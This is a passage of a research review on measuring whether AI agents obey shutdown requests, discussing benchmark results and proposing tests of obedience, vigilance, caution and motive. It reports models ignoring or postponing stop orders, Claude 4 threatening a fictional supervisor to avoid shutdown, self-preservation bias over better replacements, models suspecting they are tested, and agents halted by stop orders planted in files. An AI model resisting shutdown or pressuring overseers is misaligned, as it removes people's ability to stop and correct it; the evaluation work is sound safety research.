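The resistance and shutdown rates often add up to less than 100% because some replies, such as empty or badly formatted ones, neither stopped nor continued the task. Biyani and colleagues use the resistance rate as their main result, but the shutdown rate is closer to the formal condition of obedience, which requires the agent to shut down. For example, Fable 5 never resisted on Terminal-Bench but stopped in only 94% of the tests.

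Models sometimes failed to comply even after learning that the request's signature was genuine, and these cases made up 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat. But some of these replies may be mistakes about the format. Qwen failed to comply with 18% of plain stop orders on SWE-chat and accounts for nearly all the non-compliance with that request. Of the non-compliant replies there that the researchers could classify, nearly half accepted the order in words but chose the option to postpone.

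The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without signatures and reported large increases in non-compliance. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of removing signatures, because only the runs without them count every reply other than a stop as non-compliant. If we apply that rule to both sets of runs, the average failure rate across the seven models rises from about 10% to 17% on Terminal-Bench and from 3% to 7% on SWE-bench. DeepSeek improved on Terminal-Bench without signatures, stopping 93.3% of the time instead of 71.5%.

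A smaller test sent one plain stop order, again without a signature, to 19 models on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Seven models complied every time, but Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of the tasks and Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%.

Models can also be too willing to stop. When the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 tests and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. Shutdown instructability permits unnecessary stops, so Gemini's behaviour does not necessarily violate it. However, anyone who can edit a file that such an agent reads could switch it off.

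### The moment of the request

On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Late in the recording, models more often replied that they had nearly finished.

On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% just after the midpoint and fell to 1.9% in the final tenth. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it became less likely to call the request suspicious. A tester who sent requests only near the end would have missed most of Qwen's non-compliance. But without signatures, the overall rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 14.8% in the first tenth to 22.9% in the last. On SWE-chat it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

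These positions are measured in messages, not time or completed work. On the two benchmarks, each model also continued from its own recordings, so two models at the same position could be at different stages of a task.

### Which conditions the tests cover

In ShutdownMod's tests, the recording fixes the agent's first act (D1), the testers set the request (H), and the model supplies the response (D2). The tests do not measure S, because they run no task commands and a reply that accepts termination does not establish a lasting shutdown. Nothing in the tests corresponds to the human's utility (U).

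These tests set H from outside, as do(H = 0) requires, and the recordings include moments when nobody would have asked the agent to stop. But the tests cover only three collections of software tasks and six requests, while full obedience applies to every situation the agent could meet. They show whether a model obeys the requests testers made, which is close to weak obedience. The maths test covers more of the chain because, like the off-switch gridworld, it gives the agent access to the shutdown mechanism and records whether the agent keeps running.

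| Condition | Current evidence | What a fuller test would add |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Responses to requests at sampled points | Many more situations, and a check that the agent stays off |
| Shutdown of subagents | None from these tests | A search for anything the agent left running |
| Vigilance | Almost none | Real overseers whose requests the agent can influence |
| Caution | None from these tests | A record of how people fare after a shutdown |
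| No incentive to control the request | Indirect | Variations that separate one motive from another |

To test for subagents, a tester would have to let the agent launch real programs, shut it down, and then look for programs, scheduled jobs and other agents that were still active. A single check right after the shutdown would miss a job due to start the next morning.

### Recording vigilance and caution

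Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that ShutdownMod's tests would score an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. They suggest letting agents influence whether and when a request arrives. Thorstad recounts an earlier test that came closer to this, in which Claude 4 threatened a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down. The test shows that a model may try to influence a request, but without a real supervisor it cannot show whether the attempt would have prevented a necessary one.

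To test vigilance, a tester would have to record what the overseer knew, whether they asked for a stop, and how they fared with the agent running and with it off. Suppose 200 users of the chat assistant read the same summary of their conversation and all let it continue. The tester picks half of them at random and shuts the assistant down anyway. If those 100 do better on average than the others, the users needed to request shutdown and did not. The random split is necessary because nobody can observe the same conversation both continuing and stopping. The tester also needs a measure of how well users fare, and minutes of conversation would not provide one.

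*ShutdownMod* records only the agent's reply, so it cannot test caution either. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) offers part of the design for such a test. It interrupts web-browsing agents partway through a task by adding to, revising or partly withdrawing the user's instructions. It then compares each run with a matching uninterrupted one, including how much effort the agent needs to recover. A test of caution would instead shut the agent down at many points and measure the user's position afterwards against a neutral level.

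Suppose a coding agent is moving a company's database, and the tester stops it at one of ten equally likely points. Two come before the move begins and neither save nor lose time. Three come during the move and each leave five hours of repairs. The other five come after the move and each leave the company two hours better off. The average effect is (0 − 15 + 10)/10 = −0.5 hours, so the agent fails caution. If it first made a backup that cut the repairs to half an hour, the average would be 0.85 hours and it would pass. ShutdownMod would give the agent full marks for stopping at once, with or without the backup, and would penalise an agent that postponed the stop to leave the database usable.

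### Why motives are harder to test

Carey and Everitt point out that criteria about behaviour are easier to test than criteria about motives. A refusal can have several explanations, and the agent's own account may not help identify the right one. Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons agents gave for not complying. On SWE-bench, 52% of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the request seemed suspicious. The researchers warn that these labels do not establish why the agents carried on. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also cautions that a model's choice to keep running in an artificial scenario does not show that self-preservation motivated it.

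Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate such a motive by giving each model the same performance figures twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. In every scenario, the replacement had better average performance. A model showed bias if it recommended keeping the current system when in that role, but recommended the upgrade when in the role of the replacement. Of 23 models, 13 did so in more than 40% of scenarios. GPT-5.2-Chat did so in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%.

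Random answers would produce this reversal a quarter of the time, but they would produce the opposite reversal just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found the opposite reversal extremely rare. A more serious alternative is that the models were playing the roles they were given, as a salesperson argues for whichever product they are selling. The bias weakened when the prompt described the replacement as a continuation of the same model, which fits both role-playing and self-preservation. One could separate the two explanations by having the model speak for another system, so that its own replacement was not at stake. If the reversals were just as common, self-preservation would not be needed to explain them.

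Google DeepMind's experiment instead varied what the model stood to lose from shutdown. A model that wanted to survive should have complied less when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and Gemini's compliance did not fall. But the clear instructions had already raised compliance to 100%, so the experiment could not detect a preference for survival too weak to override them, and Google DeepMind accepts that Gemini may have a mild one. Requiring the model to give something up to influence its shutdown, as researchers did with models trained on DReST, gives a finer measure.

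Models may also respond to the test itself. A third of Gemini's non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdown included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With the original instruction to comply, the share was 89%. Using recorded sessions from real work may reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average was 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for genuine use, and at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks. However, the models under test may have rated the transcripts differently.
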